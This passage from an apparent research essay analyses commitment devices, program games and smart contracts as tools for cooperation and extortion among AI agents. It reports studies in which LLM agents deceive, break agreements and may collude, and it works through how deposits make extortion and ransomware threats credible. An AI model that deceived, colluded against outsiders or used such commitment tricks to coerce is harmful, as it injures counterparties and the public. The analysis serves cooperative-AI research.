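So program games don't select between peace and extortion. They make (1, 1) possible in the Prisoner's Dilemma without removing (0, 0), and they make (4, 6) possible in the ransom game without removing (0, 10). The right to decline the device doesn't protect the target either, because the threatener's program can still do harm if the target submits no program and refuses the demand. A target known in advance to refuse every demand would make peace more likely, but the theorems don't imply that targets will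 be like this.

### When commitments clash

When a game has many equilibria, the players may choose strategies suited to different ones. Suppose the threatener thinks the target is 50% likely to pay. It expects to gain 1.5 by binding itself to "harm if refused". The target thinks the threatener is only 30% likely to bind itself. It expects 7.6 from refusing and 6 from paying, so it binds itself to refuse. Both have reasoned correctly from their beliefs, and the resulting payoffs are (−1, 2).

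The same can happen when neither side thinks of itself as making a threat. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) describes two AI systems in a dispute over a resource. Each can create a successor locked into demanding 60% of it, but neither can quickly verify what the other has done. Both may therefore lock in the demand before discovering that their claims total 120%.

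Agents could avoid this by waiting to see what the other side does, but Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argued that they may have strong reasons not to wait. He considers agents that choose purely by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. Such an agent will threaten others if it expects them to give in, and will give in to credible threats unless its reputation matters enough. Whoever commits first can therefore largely control what the other does. An agent counts as first if the other learns of its commitment while still free to adapt, even if that commitment was not made earlier in time.

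Each agent would benefit if both took longer to think, but each has an incentive to commit before it has thought enough. *The Commitment Races problem* describes an example in which two AI systems both decide early to resist and heavily punish bullies. One counts any demand for more than Nash's bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as its standard. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into war.

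These standards can conflict. Suppose A and B have ten units to share, B has no use for more than five, and both get nothing if they disagree. Nash's solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives them five each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each player the same fraction of the most it could get, or 6⅔ for A and 3⅓ for B. If A insists on the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and B on Nash's, they demand 11⅔ units between them, and each can regard the other's demand as unfair.

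One objection is that capable AI systems would see the danger and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that the race pushes them to commit before they are wise enough to choose well. Another objection is that costly fights over threats are fairly rare among people. He answers that an AI system could bind itself much more easily, by altering its own code, and might have less reason to worry about retaliation or its reputation. These replies are better support for the claim that a disaster is possible than for the claim that it is likely, and Kokotajlo said he was not certain that the problem was a big one.

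### Bargaining before and after commitments are known

Program games usually assume that both players choose a complete program at the same moment. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, June 2026) drops this assumption. Its model has two agents, Alice and Bob, and two phases separated by a time T, the first moment when both agents know which single program each has committed to.

After T, the programs bargain. Each reports its demands and what it will do if bargaining fails, such as walk away or fight. If the demands are compatible, the agents divide the resource accordingly. If the agents commit to incompatible demands, each carries out its fallback.

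Most of the strategic decisions come before T. At any point in this phase, an agent can commit to something, open or close a channel of information about the other agent's commitments, or prepare, for example by thinking more or developing better ways to commit.

The commitments can be partial. Alice might bind herself never to accept less than half and leave everything else open. She might also hand her remaining decisions to a successor trained to follow a particular theory of decision-making, or write a strong norm of impartiality into a document that others can audit. Partial commitments let an agent influence others early without settling on a whole program while it still knows little. But they can still clash: if Alice and Bob each rule out accepting less than 60%, no split satisfies both, whatever else they have left open.

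Closing a channel can protect an agent that isn't ready to commit. Suppose Alice has a sophisticated program in mind but can't yet prove that she will use it. Bob might commit to a high demand before then, expecting her to adapt to it. If she can show him that she won't learn of his commitment, he has no reason to make it. The target in the ransom game could do the same, since a threat can't change the behaviour of someone who never hears of it. But the target must close the channel, and let the threatener know, before the threatener commits. DiGiovanni also warns that the tactic is risky because Bob might try it too.

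DiGiovanni doesn't assume that the agents have accurate beliefs about each other before T, or that they will reach an equilibrium. The folk theorems exclude the clash at (−1, 2) because it gives the threatener less than the 0 it can guarantee itself. A theory that considers only equilibria would therefore miss the worst result the two players' commitments can produce together.

The model assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that the agents have no private information. DiGiovanni doubts that relaxing these assumptions would change which measures against conflict look most promising. The model also has only two agents, so it leaves out reputation, which may matter more for extortion. A criminal with many targets has a reason to carry out one threat to frighten the next target.

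### Why promising to back down can backfire

The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that conditional commitments, which seem to offer an easy way to avoid a clash, may invite exploitation. For example, Alice could demand 60% unless she finds that Bob has committed to an incompatible demand, in which case she would take whatever is left. If Bob can see this condition, he can commit to demanding 90%, and she will settle for 10%. If she had committed to 60% unconditionally, and Bob had seen this in time, he could have got no more than 40%.

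DiGiovanni gives an example of a program that would exploit such a clause. It demands everything if it can prove that the other program would eventually accept. Otherwise, it insists on at least half and fights if the two disagree. An agent does better against this kind of opponent if the opponent can't prove that the agent would back down.

Alice may therefore prefer an unconditional demand, and so may Bob, which brings back the original problem. She could refuse to go below 50%, which would reduce what Bob can take from her. But that limit is itself an unconditional demand, and it will clash with Bob's if he has already locked in 60%. Some newer proposals have programs keep their original demands and look for a less destructive outcome only after a clash.

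### Can AI agents read each other's code?

Modern AI systems are large neural networks, and having a copy of one isn't enough to predict what it will do. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* suggests that advanced systems may be as opaque to each other as human brains are. Even an agent that rebuilt itself to be easy to read might first have secretly changed something in its surroundings. *Conditional Recall* (2025) mentions that an agent may modify its code after others have inspected it, and *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that revealing source code may be impractical.

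An agent can avoid some of these problems by writing a short program to act for it. Others then need to understand only the program, provided they can be sure it is the one that will run. Software used to have difficulty reading even short programs. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that in a 2013 tournament where programs received each other's source code, the top three ignored it and played randomly.

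Language models are much better at this. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) asked models to predict from code whether each of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84% when they replaced every name with a meaningless string. Strategies that involved chance were harder to predict.

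Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had pairs of agents, all running Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. Each program received its opponent's code and played ten rounds of either the Prisoner's Dilemma or the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid and can pick up coins at each other's expense. Each agent could then study its opponent's last program and write a new one, and the pairs did this ten times in each of ten runs. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped.

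The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, but didn't do substantially better than them. The cooperative agents lost only a moderate amount to the other two types. When the researchers modelled a population in which the more successful types become more common, the pure payoff maximisers took over in the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive type.

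It is unclear how much of the cooperation came from reading code. The programs analysed their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterwards, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma the agents moved towards simple strategies that respond to the opponent's earlier moves. Such strategies can sustain cooperation in a repeated game even when players can't see each other's code.

The games in Glass's experiment are not repeated, and the players are short documents that describe a strategy in ordinary language. One player, the dictator, either shares a sum equally or takes all of it. A language model makes this choice after reading both players' documents. Glass ran nine strategies against each other in both roles, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge. The winner, Mirror, shares with anyone who would share with it. A strategy that always shares came eighth, and one that always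 takes came last. Two other models, one from OpenAI, made the same decision as the judge in more than 96% of cases.

When Mirror meets a copy of itself, its instructions are consistent with both players sharing and with both players taking. The judge chose sharing, which Glass attributes to the judge rather than to the strategies. An interpreter can therefore make a choice that the folk theorems leave open. It would have much less room to choose in the ransom game, where a threatener can write "harm if refused".

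Two of the most successful strategies in the tournament also clashed. Cooperation Coalition takes from anyone who shares too freely, because doing so helps exploiters. Chivalry treats each player as that player would treat someone who always shares. The two therefore took from each other, much like Kokotajlo's two systems with different ideas of fairness. In Glass's model of a population under strong selection, about 80% of random starting mixtures ended with Coalition thriving and unconditional sharers dying out. In the rest, Chivalry helped the unconditional sharers survive.

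Even where cooperation is stable, agents that learn by trial and error may not find it. *Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) studies simple learners whose chance of cooperating depends on their own setting and, to some degree, on their opponent's. Each learner adjusts its own setting to raise its own payoff. By the paper's formula, with the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used here, learners that start out equally likely to cooperate or defect move towards cooperation only if their opponent's setting has more than one third as much influence on them as their own. In a version where small neural networks also had to learn how much to depend on the opponent, networks that began with no such dependence often failed to reach cooperation.

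None of this work tests whether readable programs lead to extortion. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Glass's dictator game, the hostile action always brings an immediate gain to whoever takes it, so a program loses nothing by punishing defectors. By contrast, the threatener in the ransom game loses 1 by carrying out its threat.

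## Smart contracts

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, a record that many computers maintain jointly. Anyone can read the program and see how much money it holds. Once it is running, its creator can no longer control it. One party can deploy a smart contract alone, whereas an ordinary contract binds only those who sign it.

An agent can use a smart contract to bind itself by paying in a deposit that it gets back only if it keeps its commitment. The deposit has to exceed whatever the agent could gain by breaking the commitment. Suppose Column moves first in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If Column cooperates, Row gains 0.5 by defecting, so a deposit of just over 0.5 makes Row's promise to cooperate credible.

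One weakness Schelling saw in his buyer's bet was that the seller could pay the third party to cancel it. A smart contract can avoid this by destroying a forfeited deposit, which leaves nobody to pay off.

### The case for giving them to AI agents

Software agents can already use smart contracts without any adaptation of the technology for AI. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that an agent can commit to a payment by writing and deploying a smart contract, and the recipient can check the code.

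AI agents may well need something like smart contracts. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) reports that current language-model agents break their agreements when it benefits them. Prompts that prohibited this and incentives from repeated dealings both made the agents more reliable, but often substantially reduced what they achieved. The paper concludes that agents will need real institutional incentives. Other researchers are building contracts into agent systems. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) tests agents that negotiate their own contracts, and *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses smart contracts to assign tasks to agents and track their reputations.

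Chan and colleagues want commitment devices to be part of shared infrastructure for agents, alongside identity systems and ways to undo mistakes. Agents could pledge to fund a project if enough others do the same, as on Kickstarter. Agents that develop AI could commit not to build systems above a certain capability without adequate safeguards, as long as their competitors make the same commitment.

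They acknowledge several limits. A smart contract can't enforce an agreement about, say, the condition of a building without a reliable source of information about it. If a commitment depends on an agent continuing to run, its user can escape the commitment by shutting the agent down. An agent that misunderstands its user may commit the user's money to something the user doesn't want. Agents that cooperate well may also do so at the expense of people outside the group. They do not list threats between agents among these limits.

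In *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (2023), Sun, Stephenson and colleagues argue that cooperative AI research relies too heavily on trusted mediators. Many proposals need someone to coordinate the agents or vouch for the programs they run, and that person could take bribes. Blockchains reduce the need for such trust and would let researchers test cooperation with real money at stake. In one example, two drivers receive signals telling them how fast to go, and a driver can sometimes raise their payoff by 1 by disobeying. Sun and colleagues suggest that the drivers commit to destroying more than 1 if they disobey. *Refundable Deposits* (2026) applies deposits to games with a fixed number of rounds, where cooperation tends to unravel from the last round because nobody has a reason to cooperate in it. Its scheme needs no outside funding, and no player has to subsidise another.

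Sun and colleagues warn that the parties that add transactions to a blockchain can see other people's commitments before they take effect, and can profit by placing their own immediately before or after them. They also warn that fixed penalties may be too small when breaking a commitment occasionally brings an unusually large gain, and cite an incident in which this kind of imbalance led to a loss of $20 million.

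They also expect agents to compete to be the "Stackelberg player", named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 described a dominant firm that commits first and leaves its rival to adapt. In one experiment they cite, an agent that learned to propose contracts kept nearly all the gains from cooperation.

### A deposit behind a threat

The threatener in the ransom game can use a deposit in the same way as Row. Suppose it pays 1.1 into a smart contract and will lose this money if the target refuses to pay and the threatener then leaves without doing harm. Only one outcome changes:

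| Target | Threatener | Threatener's payoff | Target's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Leaves | −1.1 (was 0) | 10 |
| Pays | Leaves | 4 | 6 |
| Refuses | Harms | −1 | 2 |
| Pays | Harms | 3 | −2 |

If the target refuses, the threatener now prefers carrying out the harm (−1) to leaving (−1.1). The target can work this out, so it pays, and the outcome moves from (0, 10) to (4, 6). Any deposit above 1 has this effect. The threatener also gets its deposit back, so the commitment costs it only fees and the use of its money for a while.

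The deposit needed to make a threat credible depends on how much the threatener would lose by carrying it out, not on how much the target would lose. If the target stood to lose 800 instead of 8, a deposit of 1.1 would still be enough. The less the threatener would lose, the smaller the deposit it needs. With the payoffs used here, capping deposits at 0.8 would allow Row's promise and block the threat, but this is a coincidence. If the threatener would lose only 0.1 by doing harm, it could make the threat with a deposit well below the cap.

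The contract also has to detect whether the threatener carried out its threat. If it would detect a failure only half the time, the deposit must exceed 2. Chan and colleagues see the shortage of reliable information about the physical world as an obstacle to useful agreements, but by making failures harder to detect, it also gives targets some protection. This protection is weakest where software can easily verify the harm, which is also where contracts between AI agents would be most useful.

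The target could respond with a deposit of its own, which it would lose if it paid a ransom. Because it gains 4 by paying when threatened, it would have to deposit more than 4 to make its refusal credible, and do so before the threatener commits.

### Games in which players can deploy contracts

Economists usually assume that players can choose only the moves in the game being analysed. *Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) shows how to analyse games whose players can also deploy smart contracts. It represents a game as a tree of possible moves, and a contract as a "cut" that removes some of its owner's future options. Choosing a contract becomes an extra move at the start, and one can solve the enlarged game by working backwards as usual.

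In the ransom game, the threatener chooses whether to do harm or leave after the target either refuses or pays. For each of these two cases, its contract can allow both options, only harm, or only leaving, which makes nine possible contracts. The threatener does best with the contract that removes the option of leaving after a refusal.

The model also shows which outcomes the player with the first contract can force when the other player has one too. To push the other player into an outcome *x*, the first player needs some alternative *y* that it can impose if the other doesn't comply, with

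*y*₂ < *x*₂,

where the subscript 2 marks the other player's payoff. The target gets 6 by paying, and the threatener can hold it to 2 if it refuses, so the threatener can force it to pay. It can't force the target to pay and suffer the harm as well, because that would leave the target with −2, which is worse than anything that could happen to it after a refusal.

Deploying the first contract is never a disadvantage in this model, since a player can always choose one that commits it to nothing. When both players have contracts, the first contract can depend on the second's terms. The first player doesn't need to understand the other's code, because it can demand one exact contract and treat anything else as a refusal, much as Tennenholtz's program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself.

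Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach found an efficient way to solve games with two contracts when players can see all earlier moves. With an unlimited number of contracts, the problem is PSPACE-hard, and nobody knows an efficient general method for problems that hard. So designers often can't calculate how contracts will change a mechanism that many agents use.

### Stackelberg attacks

A mechanism that is fair when people play by its rules can stop being fair once they can deploy their own contracts. In *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, Landis and Schwartzbach (2023) call using a contract to change a game's outcome in this way a Stackelberg attack. They define a game as Stackelberg *k*-resilient if giving contracts to any *k* players, in any order, leaves the equilibrium payoffs unchanged, and as fully resilient if this holds when every player has a contract.

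The ransom game fails with *k* = 1, as does their own example, in which one player may hand over a coin and the other can then trigger nuclear annihilation. The first player keeps the coin when there are no contracts, because the threat is empty, but the second player gets it when there is one.

They also prove that a game resilient with *k* contracts is resilient with fewer, so giving contracts to more players can't make a vulnerable game resilient. In the ransom game, a target that commits first can protect itself, but the threatener may commit first, and the definition requires safety in every order of commitment.

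Several common types of auction are not resilient. In *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms*, Landis and Schwartzbach (2023) study auctions of several identical items. Suppose there are two items and three bidders, who value an item at 2, 4 and 6 and know each other's valuations. Normally the two higher bidders each pay just over 2. But one bidder can deploy a contract under which it bids almost nothing if the others commit to bidding even less, and bids aggressively if they don't. That bidder then gets an item almost free, and the other two enter a lottery for the remaining one. These are the average payoffs, ignoring tiny amounts:

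| | Bidder who values it at 2 | Bidder who values it at 4 | Bidder who values it at 6 | Auctioneer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary auction | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| The highest bidder attacks | 1 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| The lowest bidder attacks | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

When the highest bidder attacks, no bidder loses and the auctioneer bears the whole loss. If the others refuse, the attacker bids as it would have anyway, so this is closer to collusion than to a threat. When the lowest bidder attacks, it has to threaten to bid just over 4 for an item that it values at 2. The highest bidder would get only 2 by refusing, so it accepts a lottery that gives it 3 on average, although it would have got 4 in an ordinary auction.

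The attack works if the bidders' valuations are close enough together. Landis and Schwartzbach show that when valuations are spread evenly over a range and there are many bidders, this condition very likely holds as long as the bidders outnumber the items by less than 53%. The attacker can also win over bidders with unusually high valuations by promising them a free item. The result covers auctions in which winners pay their own bid, auctions in which they pay the highest losing bid, and the system Ethereum has used since 2021 to allocate space for transactions. The result is theoretical and assumes that bidders have a good idea of each other's valuations.

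Resilience is possible, however. Landis and Schwartzbach compared two escrow mechanisms, which hold a buyer's payment until a sale is complete. In the first, the seller of a digital item publishes a fingerprint of it, and both sides pay a deposit. If the buyer disputes the delivery, the mechanism checks the item against the fingerprint and penalises whoever was wrong. Suppose the item is worth 10 to the buyer, the price is 5 and each deposit is 2. The buyer gains 5 from an honest sale. The seller can instead commit to sending the wrong item unless the buyer commits to disputing the right one. A buyer who complies loses the deposit but still gains 3, while a buyer who refuses gains nothing.

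The seller makes no more money from this attack than from an honest sale, so it is less worrying than it looks. It counts as an attack only because Landis and Schwartzbach assume that players who are otherwise indifferent prefer to make others worse off. It also shows that being able to commit can make someone more vulnerable. The seller has to deliver before the buyer decides whether to dispute, so the threat works only if the buyer can commit in advance. The mechanism is safe if only one of them can deploy a contract.

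The second mechanism is fully resilient. It sends disputes to an arbiter who is usually right, and each side pays a deposit that it loses if the arbiter rules against it. A seller who forced the buyer into a false dispute would risk losing the case, so the seller does better with an honest sale. The deposits must fall within a certain range, which is more than 1 and less than 81 if the arbiter is wrong one time in ten and the price is 9.

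### Ransomware and credible promises

The attacks described so far rely on threats or on deals at someone else's expense, but an extortionist can also profit from a promise. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains*, Landis and Schwartzbach (2023) observe that it works if the victim values the files and believes that the attacker will restore them. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a Cooperative AI Foundation report, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) infer that ransomware becomes more effective if the attacker can credibly commit to restoring the data after payment.

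A variant of the ransom game in which the threatener does the harm first shows why. The threatener spends 1 to lock data worth 8 to the target, then demands 4 to restore it. Restoring the data would cost the threatener another 1.

| What happens | Threatener's payoff | Target's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 10 |
| Attack, and the target refuses | −1 | 2 |
| Attack, payment and restoration | 2 | 6 |
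| Attack and payment, but no restoration | 3 | −2 |

Without a commitment device, the threatener would keep the money and not restore the data. The target expects this and refuses to pay, so the attack isn't worth making. But if the threatener can put up a deposit of just over 1 that it loses if it takes the money without restoring the data, the target pays. The attack then earns the threatener 2 and lowers the target's payoff from 10 to 6.

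The threatener's commitment here is a promise, and once the attack has happened, it benefits the target, which gets 6 instead of 2. It is coercive only relative to the target's situation before the attack. A device that blocked every threat and allowed every promise would therefore still help this threatener, unless it could take into account how the target lost its data.

Hammond and colleagues conclude that researchers generally can't fully separate the good uses of commitment from the bad. They also warn about rigidity. A commitment may be credible only if no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to hand dangerous decisions to machines. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, for example, was meant to guarantee nuclear retaliation even if the country's leaders were incapacitated.

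Suggested measures include keeping humans involved in high-stakes decisions, restricting which commitments AI agents may make, and designing agents that can renegotiate fairly when circumstances change. Renegotiation would weaken some threats, but it could make promises less reliable.

They see more potential for differential progress in institutions that build trust without commitment devices, such as reputation systems based on unique identifiers for agents. A threatener could use these to build a reputation for carrying out threats, but it would have to carry some out, losing 1 each time in the ransom game, and escape punishment afterwards. With a deposit, its threats can be credible to its first target, before it has harmed anyone.

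## Contracts that need every party's consent

A threatener can deploy a smart contract without anyone else's consent. The simplest proposal for barring threats is to have the device enforce a commitment only if everyone it affects has signed. In the ransom game, the target has 10 without a contract, so it won't sign one that leaves it with 6, and the outcome stays at (0, 10). In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 0 without a contract and 1 with a contract that fines defectors, so both sign.

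The proposal works because a threat has to bind the threatener even after the target refuses, and a contract that requires the target's signature binds nobody if the target refuses to sign.

A consent rule also fixes a baseline, which is what each party would get if nobody signed. In Schelling's example of the two projects, B would carry out both and A would gain 4 without doing any work. B can't bind itself to abandon the projects without A's consent, so A can decline to share the work and keep its 4. Someone who thinks B owes A nothing will see this as protecting a free rider.

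### Formal contracts between learning agents

In *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues (2024) worked out what such contracts can achieve among agents that learn by trial and error from numerical rewards. The agents play a Markov game, a game of many steps in which their actions at each step affect both their rewards and the situation they face next. Before play begins, one agent proposes a contract. If any other agent vetoes it, they all play the original game.

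A contract can only move reward between agents. For each state *s* and combination of actions *a*, it specifies a transfer θᵢ(*s*, *a*) to each agent *i*, whose reward becomes

*r*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) + θᵢ(*s*, *a*), where the transfers to all agents sum to zero.

The contract therefore can't create reward or order anyone to do harm, although it can make harm pay.

Haupt and colleagues prove that if every agent can observe the whole state and the range of possible contracts is rich enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium is socially optimal, meaning it maximises total reward. The folk theorems for program games don't rule out bad equilibria.

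The Prisoner's Dilemma shows why the theorem holds. Suppose Row proposes that anyone who defects against a cooperator must pay the cooperator 2, and that Column must pay Row 1 if both cooperate. If Column accepts, the payoffs become:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2, 0 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| Row defects | −0.5, 1.5 | 0, 0 |

Each player now does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. Column ends up with 0, which is what it would get by rejecting the contract, and Row could add a tiny payment to make sure that it accepts. Since Row can always propose this contract, it won't settle for an outcome that gives it less than 2, and only mutual cooperation produces enough reward for that. In general, the proposer can secure

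*W* − Σ *d*ⱼ,

where *W* is the largest possible total reward and *d*ⱼ is what each other agent *j* would get without the contract.

The result depends on a single proposer and can fail if several agents make proposals. The fines must also outweigh any gain from breaking the contract, and somebody must be able to detect the breach. When agents see only part of the state, Haupt and colleagues prove the weaker result that a richer range of contracts leads to higher welfare.

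A further difficulty is that learning agents can't tell what a contract is worth until they have some experience of playing under it. Haupt and colleagues developed a training method to address this and tested it in single-move games and in simulations of traffic, pollution management and the use of a shared resource.

Later work varied the design. In *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a principal offers payments to learning agents, and can maximise their total welfare in dilemmas that unfold over many steps while changing their rewards very little. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* uses no payments. Each agent announces the action it plans to take, sees the other agents' plans and decides whether to commit. If all of them commit, they must carry out their plans; otherwise, they all act freely. In the tests, agents trained this way earned more than agents that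 used contracts to transfer reward.

### Contracts written by language models

Language models can write their own contracts, and enforcement strongly affects how they behave. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models play four games in which, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by defecting at the others' expense. Each model proposed a contract, the players voted, and the winning contract took effect only if the players accepted it. On a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates, the models averaged 0.07 in the unmodified games and 0.80 with contracts. Playing repeatedly against the same opponent raised the average to 0.59, but when players changed partners and saw each other's detailed history, it rose only to 0.23. When the researchers simulated a population in which the more successful models became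 more common, contracts brought the average almost to 1.

The guarantee from the single-proposer theorem does not apply to this design, because every player can make a proposal. Tewolde and colleagues note that rejecting every contract and always defecting is still an equilibrium, but the models seldom reached it.

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* tested six models in a board game in which players often need each other's coloured chips to reach a goal. Without contracts, the models broke an average of 32% of their promises to supply chips for a partner's move. When a program enforced these promises, the players' joint reward rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum.

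The form of the contract also mattered. In another version, a judge model reread the negotiation at every turn and decided which moves the agreement covered. On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal in 46% of games with the judge, compared with 61% without a contract and 79% with the program. The agreements were about as generous in both versions, but players with the judge seemed to rely on them too heavily and made fewer of the additional deals they needed.

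Consent protects an agent only if it understands what it is signing. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, pairs of models negotiated a catering contract and then had to carry it out as prices changed, food spoiled and deliveries were lost. In one of the more unpredictable environments, only three of nine pairings agreed on contracts that benefited both sides. The models also tended to leave out clauses for things going wrong unless prompted to include them. Nothing enforced these contracts, and the models broke them in 16% to 90% of episodes against cooperative partners. Automatic enforcement would have prevented the breaches, but it would also have held agents to contracts they should not have signed.

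### Threats made through another device

The target's veto protects it only as long as refusing leaves it with 10. Suppose the threatener has already used a deposit on a blockchain to commit itself to harming the target unless it signs. Refusing is now worth 2 to the target and signing 6, so it signs. The consent device receives a contract that both parties prefer to having none.

If the threatener can choose the contract's terms, the target may do even worse. The largest possible total payoff in the ransom game is 10. Without the outside threat, the target has all of it, so the threatener can gain nothing by proposing a contract. With the threat in place, the target would get only 2 by refusing, so the threatener can ask for almost 8. The total is 10 in both cases, so both count as socially optimal behaviour.

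The consent device may even help the threatener collect. A target that agrees to pay a monthly fee could ordinarily stop once the danger had passed, but a signed contract would bind it to keep paying.

A stronger veto would let players cancel commitments made elsewhere. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) analyses a version in which players first commit to payments and any of them can then void all the commitments. In one example, two players start with 0 each. If both switch to another action, the first gets 10 and the second gets −3. If only one switches, each gets −2. The first player can commit to paying the second just over 1 if both switch. If each then expects the other to switch, both do so, and the second player ends up with just above −2, although it had 0 before the offer. With a veto, the second player could insist on a payment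 of 6, which would leave the first player with 4 and the second with 3.

Geffner and colleagues consider such a veto unrealistic in most settings because it assumes that players can nullify other people's binding contracts. The target of a threat made on another blockchain cannot do this.

### Harm to people who haven't signed

A consent rule is supposed to cover everyone a contract affects, but software can easily check only the signatures of the people the contract binds. If the device requires only those signatures, a threatener can get around the rule by signing a contract with an accomplice. The threatener agrees to pay the accomplice 1.1 if the target refuses and the threatener then leaves without doing harm. This makes the threat credible, just as a deposit of 1.1 would.

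This threat has the same weakness as Schelling's buyer's bet. After a refusal, the accomplice will receive nothing if the threatener does the harm, so both would be better off if the accomplice released the threatener for a payment of 0.5. The threat is therefore firm only if the accomplice won't renegotiate or the device prevents the two parties from amending the contract.

Contracts can also hurt outsiders without any threat. Hammond and colleagues describe collusion as generally meaning secretive cooperation at the expense of other parties. Two shops fixing prices would both sign a contract that fines price cuts. The theorem on formal contracts doesn't protect their customers, because it maximises the total reward of the agents in the game, and the customers aren't among them. In zero-sum games, the signatories' total gain equals everyone else's total loss. Tewolde and colleagues warn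 that their own cooperation mechanisms could support collusion.

Firms can also collude tacitly, keeping prices high without any agreement. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) argues that, because of this risk, AI agents should need certification before they make market decisions. It also discusses the objection that experiments showing tacit collusion use very simple markets, and that collusion may not last where there are many firms or conditions change quickly. Enforceable contracts would make this objection less reassuring, because the threat of a fine can keep firms colluding where a tacit understanding would collapse. However, competition authorities can find a contract if it is on a public register.

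Requiring a signature from everyone affected would be too strict. A competitor could veto a useful contract just because it stood to lose business. People who were barely affected could also demand payment for signing. Row and Column gain 2 between them by cooperating, so if three neighbours each asked for 1, there would be no contract. A workable rule has to specify which losses entitle someone to a veto, and people will disagree about that for the same reasons they disagree about baselines.

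### Who keeps the gain

Row's contract in the Prisoner's Dilemma gives Row the entire gain of 2 and leaves Column with 0. Column is no worse off than before, and Row hasn't threatened it. This is a bare demand like the one Schelling's buyer makes, and a consent rule allows it. If Column proposed the contract instead, the payoffs would be reversed, so each player has a strong reason to want to be the proposer.

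Models don't always use such an advantage. On some boards in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, one player could finish alone while the other needed help. When the players negotiated over their final points, on 39% of these boards only one player received points from the other. Finishing was worth 20 points, and stronger players that made take-it-or-leave-it offers came out 7.4 points ahead on average. But when players negotiated over which squares to pay for, 49% of the contracts on these boards were even. With contracts of this kind, the weaker player's reward was 68% higher than without a contract, and the stronger player's didn't change significantly.

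The models may have failed to see how to use their position, since a player that wants favourable terms has to plan a new route while negotiating the contract for it. The tested models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, accepted 86% of contracts on average, and more capable models may drive harder bargains.

The gains were also uneven in CoopEval. With contracts available, Google's Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, which is more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. OpenAI's older GPT-4o averaged 0.45.

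### How courts treat coerced contracts

Courts also face the problem of coerced signatures. Under the doctrine of duress, they may set aside a contract that somebody signed because of a threat. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Duress by Threat* (2016) explains the usual requirements. The threat must be improper, the victim must have had no reasonable alternative, and the threat must have induced the victim to sign. It doesn't matter if a braver person would have refused. A supplier that threatens to withhold goods unless the buyer pays extra hasn't committed duress if the buyer could get identical goods elsewhere.

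The victim of such a threat can choose whether to cancel the contract. According to the Max Planck Encyclopedia of European Private Law, English courts have recognised economic duress since the 1970s, including cases where one party extorts a change to a contract by threatening to break it.

The doctrine replaces the consent device's baseline with an earlier one. When the target signs for a payoff of 6, the device compares that payoff with the 2 the target would get by refusing, whereas a court can compare it with the 10 the target had before the threat.

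But cancelling coerced contracts can hurt the people it is meant to protect. In *The Law of Duress and the Economics of Credible Threats*, Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2004) argue that when someone threatens to stop dealing with a weaker party, courts should enforce the resulting agreement if the threat was credible, because otherwise the stronger party would carry it out. Their *Credible Coercion* (2004) applies the argument to coercion more generally. Cancelling the contract helps the victim only if the threat was a bluff or if the prospect of cancellation deters people from making threats.

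Their argument can be put in numbers. Suppose a device blocks coerced contracts with probability *v*, and that a threatener whose contract the device blocks carries out the harm it has bound itself to do. The threatener then expects 4(1 − *v*) − *v*, or 4 − 5*v*, from making the threat, while the target expects 6 − 4*v*:

| Chance of blocking a coerced contract | Threatener's expected payoff from a threat | Target's expected payoff if threatened |
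|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| 0.9 | −0.5 | 2.4 |

Up to a detection probability of 0.8, threats are still profitable and better detection only makes the target worse off, so a mediocre duress detector may be worse than none. Above 0.8, a threatener that knows the odds will leave the target alone, and the target keeps its 10.

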